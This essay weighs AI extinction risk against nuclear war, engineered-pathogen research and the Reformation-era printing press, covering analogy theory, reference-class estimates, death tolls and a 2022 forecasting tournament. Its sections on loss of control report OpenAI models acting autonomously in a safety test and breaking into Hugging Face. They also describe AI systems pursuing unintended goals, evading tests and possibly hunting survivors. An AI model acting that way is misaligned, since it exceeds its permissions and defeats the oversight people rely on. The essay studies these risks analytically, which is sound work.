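# AI risk compared with nuclear war, engineered pathogen research and the printing press

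## The three historical cases and the claim about AI

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a "global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". The organisers explained in the preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and said they hoped a very short text would open up the discussion.

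People who argue about advanced AI have repeatedly compared it to nuclear war and pandemics, often narrowing the pandemic comparison to laboratories that make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Others compare it to the printing press and the religious wars that followed. All three comparisons bear on how bad the harm from AI could be and how much warning people would get.

The 2023 statement carried weight because of who signed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science) for their work on neural networks, headed the list. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories had worked on the older dangers, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and several professors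 who study pandemics. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and who led AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed by the day of publication, and neither had Meta's leaders, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

The signatories agreed to a narrower claim than it may seem, because two dangers can deserve equal priority without being equally likely, equally deadly or alike in how they come about. The heading of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war", which is a claim about size. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, drew a lesson about timing instead. He wanted people to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before anyone built an atomic bomb, and he remarked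 that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19.

### What people fear from advanced AI

Researchers have sorted the dangers of AI in many ways, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the choice of categories as fairly subjective. A division into three is common, though. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The gravest fears in these categories are misuse, loss of control and social upheaval.

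Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI system. Criminals already use AI in fraud and cyberattacks. The larger fear is that AI will let beginners do things that once took years of training. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists biotechnology among the fields where this could happen. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Being unable to rule this out is weaker than having evidence that the models would help. An attacker would also need materials and equipment, and nobody knows exactly how much of an obstacle those remain.

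Loss of control is harm from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and that the developers cannot stop. A system can learn the wrong goal during training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, which was harmless in a game. It had learned to reach a location, which in training had looked the same as learning to collect the coin. Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for loss of control: the system must have abilities that could defeat human oversight, it must tend to use them that way, and somebody must deploy it where it has the access to do damage.

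Experts disagree sharply about how likely that combination is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others hold that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not cause a loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI's models, acting autonomously during a safety test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The break-in makes that judgment look dated, though it falls well short of a situation in which people cannot regain control, or can do so only through extreme sacrifice.

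AI could cause upheaval in society simply because very many people and institutions use it at once, even if nobody misuses it and no system malfunctions. Employers could replace workers, people could lose the ability to agree on what is true, and power could gather in the few firms and countries that own the best systems. The United Nations panel warned that such a concentration of power could enable authoritarian rule. Some writers think this kind of upheaval is the real danger. *Today's AI Threat*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticizes the 2023 statement for evoking the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. It proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison, because the damage would spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to trace or predict.

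These dangers overlap. If governments and companies hand over more and more decisions to AI for convenience, people could end up with little control even though no system ever resisted them. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, but it could just as easily be classed as upheaval.

### The three precedents

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released energy, a process they named fission. Other physicists soon showed that each split also frees neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August. No state has used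 nuclear weapons in war since. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and both powers had far stronger hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s. In the mid-1980s the world's arsenals held roughly 70,000 warheads, nearly all American or Soviet.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The experiments relevant here could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, and some of them need little technology. *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023) describes serial passaging, in which a researcher infects an animal or cell culture, uses the pathogen that grows there to infect the next, and repeats the process, selecting variants with the desired trait each round. Scientists have ordinary reasons for such work. For example, they adapt viruses to infect mice so that they can test new drugs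 on the mice. They also look for mutations that would make a circulating virus more dangerous, so that health authorities can watch for them. Only a small part of the field deals with pathogens that could spread widely among people, but researchers often cannot tell beforehand whether a change will strengthen or weaken a pathogen.

Critics fear that an enhanced pathogen could start a pandemic if it escaped by accident or someone released it on purpose. That fear grew after experiments in 2011 and 2012 on how the H5N1 bird flu virus might pass between mammals, and again with the unresolved dispute over whether COVID-19 began in a laboratory. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous research broadly, as work that could have significant negative consequences for society and that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk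 of any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect, helping it resist treatment or vaccines, and recreating an extinct agent. The policy bars federal funding for all such research.

The events in the printing case unfolded more slowly. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450, and by 1500 printers had opened shops in more than two hundred European towns. In 1517 Martin Luther, a friar and professor at Wittenberg, issued ninety-five theses against the sale of indulgences, by which the Church remitted punishment for sin in return for money. Printers in several cities reissued the theses that year. Western Christianity split over the following decades, and wars between Catholics and Protestants broke out in the German lands, France and elsewhere. The worst of them, the Thirty Years' War, began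 with a revolt of Protestant nobles in Bohemia in 1618, drew in Denmark, Sweden, France and Spain, and ended with the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, nearly two hundred years after Gutenberg's first printing. The order of events alone does not establish how much the press contributed to the wars.

### Which precedent goes with which danger

Nuclear weapons are mainly a misuse risk, because people decide whether to use them. The relevant questions are who has the weapons, what would lead their holders to use them and what stops them from doing so.

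Gain-of-function research is the closest match for loss of control. Capable people make something dangerous for respectable reasons and fail to contain it, and it then spreads without their help. Printing corresponds to upheaval in society. Millions of people came to use it for their own purposes, and any harm it did came through the resulting changes in belief and authority. The United Nations panel notes that many now class AI as a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for something that most of the economy uses, such as electricity. The panel also points to a difference in pace, citing the 100 million users that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had two months after its release. The economist Tyler Cowen has instead used printing to argue that nobody can foresee what such a technology will do.

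These pairings are a guide to what each comparison is useful for, but people don't always keep to them. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) compares AI to engineered pathogen research in order to discuss misuse, since published findings about a pathogen can help a terrorist as well as a doctor. The nuclear age also had dangers other than a decision to attack, including false alarms and an arms race that neither side could easily leave.

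None of the three cases is a good precedent for AI systems that themselves pursue harmful goals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) separates four causes of catastrophe: malicious use (intentional), a race between companies or armies (structural), careless organisations (accidental) and AI systems' own harmful goals (internal). Bombs and printing presses have no goals. Pathogen research is the closest comparison because a virus copies itself and evolves, but a virus cannot notice that someone is testing it or plan a way around a lock. If the internal cause is the main one, all three precedents leave out an important part of the risk.

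### Severity and warning

Severity, or how bad an outcome is, has four measures: the number of deaths, the share of the population killed, the duration of the harm, and whether recovery is possible. Outcomes can rank differently on each measure. One million deaths would be a fifth of the population of a country of five million, but about one in eight thousand of the people now alive. A flood may kill as many people in a night as a famine does in three years, but the famine also stunts the growth of a generation of children. Recovery is possible after a city burns down but not after a species dies out.

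The last measure distinguishes what writers on the subject call an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Extinction is the worst possible result on every measure, but a permanent collapse might not be, since many people could survive it. Severity also doesn't measure likelihood. Someone can accept that AI could in principle end human life and still think the chance is too small to worry about, and much of the disagreement over the 2023 statement is about likelihood.

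Warnings also come in four kinds, which can be illustrated by a house with bad wiring. A forecast is a warning by reasoning or calculation before any harm has occurred. An electrician might inspect the house and conclude that the cables will overheat some winter when every heater is on. A near miss is an event that came close to catastrophe but did little or no harm, such as a socket that begins to smoke before somebody cuts the power. A small accident is a real but limited harm of the same kind as the one feared, such as a wiring fire that burns the kitchen before the fire brigade saves the rest of the house. A demonstration, such as Hiroshima, is an event so large and plain that nobody can go on disputing the danger. In the wiring example, the house next door, which has the same wiring, burns down with people inside, and the whole street calls the electrician.

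Warnings weaker than a demonstration leave room for argument. If a family is told that the wiring in their house will cause a fire, they can reply that the house has stood for forty years. If a socket smokes, they can take it as proof of danger, or as proof that somebody will always smell the smoke. After a kitchen fire, they can dispute whether it was the same kind of harm, since a fire started by a pan of hot oil is not evidence about the wiring. A demonstration ends these arguments, but it requires somebody else's house to burn. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, write that nuclear controls were a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that governments will regulate AI without a comparable disaster.

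There is no earlier case of human extinction to learn from. A smaller catastrophe might serve as a demonstration if it came first and people took it as evidence about the larger one. Otherwise they would have to act on forecasts, near misses and small accidents, all of which a determined doubter can explain away. The United Nations (2026) described the same problem when it released its panel's findings in July, saying that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

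## What an argument from analogy can establish

AI has not caused a catastrophe on the scale people fear, so people look for evidence in things that have already happened. In an argument from analogy, philosophers call the familiar thing the source and the unfamiliar one the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the argument as an inference that because the source and the target are alike in certain known respects, some further feature of the source, or something close to it, also belongs to the target.

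Arguments from analogy can be very good or nearly worthless. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing drugs against muscle spasms when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S. Until then researchers had seen that effect only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine would also relieve pain, and it did. The curved tail was a decent clue to how the drug acted on the body. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that several have moons and that all rotate, and he concluded that they might well be inhabited. Reid had plenty of similarities, but nobody knew of any way a moon would help to produce life.

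### The connection that has to carry over

Counting similarities is an unreliable way to grade an analogy, because properties don't come in fixed units and whoever makes the argument chooses the list. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, there is a nine in ten chance that they will agree in the next. But an advocate can count "strategically important", "useful to armies" and "the object of a race between great powers" as three similarities between AI and nuclear weapons, where a critic would count one.

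Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The source and the target must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally related to the feature that the argument infers in the target. And the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that causal relation.

These conditions look a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, such as colour and the power to melt metal. He correctly predicted that lightning would share a thirteenth, an attraction to metal points, although he knew of no cause that tied it to the other twelve.

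Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows for such cases. It requires a clear connection in the source between the shared properties and the inferred one, which can be a cause, a mathematical proof or some other dependable relation. It also requires a reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. A difference between the two cases weakens the argument only if it means the connection doesn't hold in the target. Whether "AI is software and a bomb is not" is a good objection therefore depends on what the comparison is meant to prove.

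Even a good analogy may establish less than people want. Calling a claim plausible can mean that it deserves investigation or that it has a particular probability, and Bartha defends analogies only as a way to establish the first, weaker conclusion. Franklin ended his list of similarities between lightning and electricity with "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can run the experiment on human extinction, so it is tempting to treat the analogy as if it were the experiment's result.

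### One comparison that passes and one that fails

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a comparison by the philosopher Toby Ord that does well on Bartha's test. Soviet spies got the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, despite its strict security. Ord concluded that AI developers should not rely on secrecy to keep rivals far behind and so leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system. The secrets leaked because a rival badly wanted the knowledge, many people needed it to do their work, and some of them passed it on. The same could happen at an AI company. The analogy still holds even though AI is software, because files are easier to carry away than uranium. Ord also expected key ideas to leak at a similar rate, but one wartime project is too little evidence for that.

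The comparison between AI research and computer security fails when the harm from AI can't be patched. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because the maker can then write a patch, and some people have argued from this that AI researchers should publish freely too. Matthijs Maas, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), points out that AI research may have no equivalent of the patch. If a new system makes convincing fraud cheap, no software update can make people less trusting. The argument works better for AI systems that find flaws in software, because the maker can still fix those flaws.

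The analogy with nuclear technology does not establish that the risk from AI is "on scale with nuclear war". Hatz found that writers usually justify the comparison by noting that both technologies could transform the world, have peaceful and military uses, grew out of scientific breakthroughs and matter to the balance of power. None of these features is what kills people in a nuclear war, and electricity has most of them. To show that AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war, someone would have to describe how it would do so, and the conclusion would then rest on that description rather than on the analogy.

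### Illustration and evidence

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2024 that analogies in AI debates often stand in for evidence, and that people choose them for the images they evoke. One of his examples was a comparison that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had mentioned between training an AI system and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but maul its owner when grown. Barnett asked why nobody compares it to raising a golden retriever. He argued that the chimpanzee illustrates that a creature raised kindly could turn out dangerous, but gives no reason to expect that AI will.

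One critic replied that the dog is the stranger choice, since people have domesticated very few species. Barnett answered that developers select AI systems for good behaviour, much as breeders selected dogs, and that nobody has done this with chimpanzees. He has a point on Bartha's test, because selection is a large part of what makes dogs safe. But trainers can select only for the behaviour they see. For example, the video-game agent that ignored the coin once researchers moved it had done well in training. The argument is now about how training works and no longer about animals, which is roughly what Barnett was asking for.

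Defenders of analogies also say that many are meant to explain an idea, not to serve as evidence. Someone new to the concept of a dual-use technology, meaning one that can both help and harm, will understand it faster with gain-of-function research as an example. The argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on this example. Barnett accepts this use of analogy but objects when the comparison is the only argument offered.

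A stronger reply is that nobody can reason about technology that doesn't exist yet without relying on comparisons with things that do, so a writer who avoids open comparisons may be making hidden ones. One reader took Barnett's own sketch of AI systems growing up inside human society as a comparison with children. Barnett answered that he had labelled it as a picture, not an argument. Stating a comparison openly at least gives critics a specific claim to challenge.

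Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI lists 55 analogies in five groups: what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (a judge, a weapon) and its side effects (a pollutant). Nuclear weapons appear as an example of a "critical strategic asset", a label that Maas connects with geopolitics, races between states and the spread of the technology to more countries, but not with the number of people who might die. The survey has no separate entry for the printing press.

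The choice of analogy can shift people's views somewhat, even when it gives them no new information. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured policing and punishment, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures resembling public health. Most of the second group still preferred policing, but by a smaller majority.

### What 43 studies of the nuclear case can show

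Hatz reviewed more careful comparisons. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that paired artificial intelligence with nuclear terms such as "arms control", then followed up their reference lists. She required each work to engage with a nuclear case or theory and to make recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks, and she kept 43. These criteria are reasonable for a review of lessons, but they would probably exclude a writer who studied the nuclear record and found nothing useful in it, so the collection is a poor guide to how often the comparison succeeds.

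The works cover four problem areas: the early development of a technology and the first attempts to govern it, strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within a country. The comparison with AI is different in each. Works on early development compare AI to fission between 1938 and 1945, when a bomb was only a possibility. Works on domestic regulation compare it to a nuclear power station, where the worst accident would be far smaller than a nuclear war. "The nuclear analogy" can therefore refer to dangers of very different severity.

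Critics of the nuclear comparison point to large differences, such as the leading role of private companies in AI. Hatz replies that, despite these differences, the nuclear case can still supply concepts, offer cautionary lessons, and widen the range of policies people will consider. She is right, but none of these uses supports a claim about how severe an AI catastrophe would be.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed the concept of deterrence from nuclear strategy. They adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals could sabotage its systems. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* separates predictive from conceptual uses of analogy, and this use is conceptual. A theory of deterrence takes the threatened damage as an input, so it can't be used to estimate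 how much damage AI would do.

Cautionary lessons contain predictions. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. One of the works Hatz reviewed infers from this that rivals would distrust an AI agreement that locked in one country's advantage. The inference rests on a plausible cause, but it concerns whether control would work. Failed control could make a catastrophe more likely without determining how many people it would kill.

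The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed giving an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Since serious officials proposed this, a similar plan for AI is not absurd. But they were writing after Hiroshima, so their example supports an equally bold AI policy only for someone who already believes AI is comparably dangerous. Hatz notes that writers often choose the nuclear comparison because of the size of the potential harm, so citing the comparison's popularity as evidence of that harm would be circular.

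### Putting a number on it

Barnett accepts analogies as evidence when someone collects all the relevant cases instead of picking a favourite. Those cases form a reference class, which is used to estimate the probability of a new case. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple way to calculate that probability, called the rule of succession. If an outcome has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it occurs in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The formula comes from treating every frequency between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, then updating on the results of the trials. Human extinction has never occurred, so *s* is zero and the rule gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2).

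Suppose a historian lists 200 major inventions, none of which ended humanity. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next one will is 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. Now suppose the historian keeps only the five technologies on the list able to kill millions: gunpowder weapons, high explosives, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. The chance becomes 1 in 7, or about 14%. Changing the list raises the estimate almost thirtyfold without any new information about AI.

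The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses one that gives more weight to frequencies near 0 and near 1, which changes the formula to (*s* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). The table applies both formulas to classes of several illustrative sizes.

| Reference class | Past cases | Laplace's rule | Freitas-Groff's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions of every kind | 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.025% |
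| Major inventions | 200 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Technologies able to kill millions | 5 | 14% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons alone | 1 | 33% | 25% |
| No precedent | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The bottom row shows that both formulas give even odds when there is no evidence, and each harmless precedent lowers that figure. The high numbers for small classes therefore come mostly from a lack of evidence. The choice of class also assumes an answer about how severe the risk from AI is, which is the question in dispute. Putting AI among technologies able to kill millions assumes that it could do so, while putting it among all major inventions treats it as no more dangerous than the average invention.

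Freitas-Groff's estimates of the risk per invention, for inventions that once seemed threatening, range from 0.61% to 6.33%, which correspond to roughly 81 and 7 past cases. He also calculated how high that risk could have been before humanity's chance of surviving all the cases fell below 1%. The limit is about 5.5% for the longer record and about 49% for the shorter one, so seven harmless precedents rule out very little. Even a long record is flawed evidence, since nobody would have been left to record an invention that wiped out humanity.

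The estimate also depends on which outcome is counted. Two of the five technologies, gunpowder weapons and high explosives, have each killed millions of people in war, so Laplace's rule gives a 3 in 7 chance, or 43%, that a sixth will do the same. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists seven past upheavals, including printing and nuclear weapons, and concludes that societies eventually absorbed them all, though the paper still allows for extreme risks from AI. The list includes the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people by most estimates, so even a disaster that severe can count as absorbed.

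Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction from AI has no usable reference class and that analysts choose one by intuition. They contrast extinction from AI with asteroid impacts, where astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small collisions to the rare large ones. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* explains that the asteroid data eventually outweigh whatever assumption the analyst started with. No such data exist for AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after AI experts and expert forecasters had spent months trying to persuade one another, their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were 3% and 0.38%, respectively.

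Freitas-Groff accepts that people can keep proposing rival reference classes indefinitely, but thinks comparing them shows which class a given level of worry depends on. His estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the high ones depend heavily on what humans did to other species. The comparison helps locate a disagreement but doesn't settle which class is right, and he offers the numbers as a starting point.

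### One run of history

A single case can sometimes support a general conclusion. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that one careful experiment may be enough if the experimenter controls the materials and understands the background conditions. Nobody controlled the conditions when atomic bombs were dropped in 1945 or when the Reformation began in 1517. If nuclear deterrence works well, one would expect the long peace since Nagasaki, but the same peace might have come from luck if deterrence works badly. Distinguishing between these explanations would require evidence from several Cold Wars. Similarly, there is no Reformation Europe without printing presses to compare with the real one.

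Pathogen research is a partial exception, because laboratory accidents recur and people can count them to get a rate. But that count doesn't give a rate for pandemics caused by enhanced pathogens, of which there is no undisputed case.

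## How the size of the worst outcomes compares

No event in the three comparisons has killed more than a few per cent of humanity. The worst outcome in the table below, a large nuclear war, has occurred only in simulations. Ranges show where historians and statisticians disagree, and the last column shows whether each figure is a count, an estimate or the output of a model.

| Event | Deaths | Share of population | Duration | Recovery | Kind of figure |
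|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | 110,000–210,000 by the end of the year | Under 0.01% of the world | Two bombings, months of deaths | Both cities rebuilt | Estimate from surveys |
| COVID-19, reported deaths | 7 million | 0.09% of the world | About three years | Life expectancy back by about 2023 | Count |
| COVID-19, excess deaths, 2020–21 | 15 million | 0.2% of the world | Two years | As above | Statistical model |
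| Influenza, 1918–20 | 17–50 million | 1–3% of the world | About two years | Population growth soon resumed | Estimate from partial records |
| Thirty Years' War, German lands | 3–7 million | 15–35% | Thirty years | By the early 1700s | Estimate from local records |
| Thirty Years' War, Europe | 4.5–8 million | 5–10% | Thirty years | Within decades | Estimate from local records |
| India–Pakistan nuclear war, 100 small weapons | 255 million from famine | 4% of the world | About ten years of cooling | Unknown | Simulation |
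| India–Pakistan nuclear war, 500 larger weapons | 2.5 billion from famine | 37% of the world | About ten years of cooling | Unknown | Simulation |
| US–Russia nuclear war | 5.3 billion from famine | 80% of the world | More than ten years of cooling | Unknown | Simulation |

Of these figures, only the reported COVID-19 deaths were counted, and that count is too low because many people died without being tested. The World Health Organization reached its figure of 15 million by estimating how many people would have died in 2020 and 2021 without the pandemic and subtracting that number from how many did die. Much of the world kept poor records of deaths in 1918, which is why some estimates for the influenza go as high as 100 million. Nobody knew exactly how many people were in Hiroshima on the morning of the bombing.

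The table includes the two pandemics because they show what a virus can do once it spreads, wherever it came from. Likewise, the death toll of the Thirty Years' War is the same however much printing contributed to the war.

### Why the printing case looks both small and large

By these estimates the Thirty Years' War killed fewer people than COVID-19. But only about 550 million people were alive at the time, so the war killed roughly 1% of humanity, which today would be about 80 million people. The German lands had perhaps 20 million inhabitants and suffered most of the deaths. If modern Germany lost the same share, between 13 and 29 million people would die. Most of the dead were civilians who caught diseases or starved as armies passed through. Parts of the north-east and south-west lost more than half their people, while some north-western districts lost few.

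The result depends on which population the deaths are divided by, and choosing a smaller one can make any of these cases look worse. The bomb killed perhaps 140,000 of about 350,000 people in Hiroshima, or 40%, a larger share than the Thirty Years' War killed in the German lands. For AI, the share of the world's population is the most useful measure, since the feared harm is global. By that measure, the Thirty Years' War is close to the 1918 influenza, and the two atomic bombs rank last by a wide margin.

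Neither the 1918 influenza nor the largest simulated nuclear war ends in human extinction. Even on the highest estimate, the influenza left about 95% of people alive, and the world's population was soon growing again. The simulated war leaves over a billion people with enough food to live on. Whether they could rebuild is unknown, so a permanent collapse remains possible.

### How much of the nuclear figure depends on soot

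In 2022 a team of climate and food scientists modelled six nuclear wars, each lasting a week, and found that most of the deaths came from hunger. Bombs dropped on cities start firestorms, whose heat carries soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The team put the resulting weather into models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how many calories each country would have.

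In the smallest simulated war, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Five million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere, and the world's main crops yield 7% fewer calories. In the largest, fought mainly by the United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons send up 150 million tonnes of soot. Temperatures over farmland fall by as much as 14.8°C, and crop calories drop by about 90% three to four years after the war.

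The death tolls also depend heavily on what people do. The team assumed that countries stop trading food and that stocks run out within a year. It also assumed that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day, enough to survive, and gives everyone else nothing. The famine figures are the number of people with no food at the end of the second year.

Under these rules, ending trade would leave about 5% of people, or 350 million, without food even with no war and normal harvests. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, for which the team also assumed that people would eat half the grain now fed to animals. If countries instead shared all their food equally, wasted none of it and ate all the crops grown for animals, everyone could survive the 500-weapon war that would otherwise starve 2.5 billion people.

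The simulations leave out greenhouses, hardier crops and unusual foods such as seaweed, which could save lives, as well as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would cause more deaths. The team also did not subtract the 360 million people the bombs would kill directly in the largest war before calculating how many would need food, so adding that number to the 5.3 billion would count some people twice.

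The biggest dispute is over how much soot a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from a 100-weapon war and found that too little soot would get there to cool the planet much. Climate modellers replied that Los Alamos had simulated a suburb containing far less fuel than a dense Asian city. Forest fires offer a partial test. After large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months, as the models predict. Those fires put up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war modelled. They show that soot can rise that high, but not how much a burning city would produce.

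Some people also suspect the researchers' motives, since many of the researchers have campaigned for arms control. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* quotes a team of forecasters who raised this suspicion but admitted they couldn't tell whether the campaigning had led to the frightening models or the other way around. The models' figure of 5.3 billion is best taken as conditional on soot rising in the assumed amounts and trade collapsing.

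### The 2022 tournament

For AI, which has no row in the table, we have only people's judgments of the odds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, collected these with unusual care in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and related dangers, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they wrote down their reasoning, argued with one another and could revise their numbers.

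The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. No real event in the table above would count as a catastrophe, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, doubted whether anything in recorded history would. He thought the Black Death killed enough people but took too long.

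| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that danger |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% |

The pathogen figures combine natural and engineered pathogens, but engineered ones account for nearly all of the superforecasters' figure. Their median for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens was 0.8%. The organisers asked these questions in a separate survey and kept them out of the team discussions because they feared giving attackers ideas. Only seven biological risk experts completed the survey at the end of the tournament, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up those results with the institute, so the 1.01% is weak evidence.

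The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median for catastrophe implies, roughly, that one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in fifty. For the experts, the figures are one in four and one in fifteen. Alexander suggests the difference arises because people on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, but an AI could deliberately hunt for survivors. Some participants replied that an AI would have little reason to spend resources on this, as Rose Hadshar reports in an account of the AI forecasts written with the institute.

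### Why the experts and superforecasters disagreed

Doubts about whether powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of six.

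The experts and superforecasters largely agreed on questions where they could extrapolate from a record, but disagreed about events that have never happened. Alexander's example of agreement is how often the World Health Organization would declare an international health emergency. The experts' estimate of the risk from nuclear weapons was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may therefore have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

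The experts were also an unusual sample. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a gathering of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been those who took such risks most seriously. But one superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, who was more worried about AI than most, thought many of the others mistook recent progress for hype.

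Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would come soon enough to embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens, so part of the disagreement may come from general outlook and have little to do with AI.

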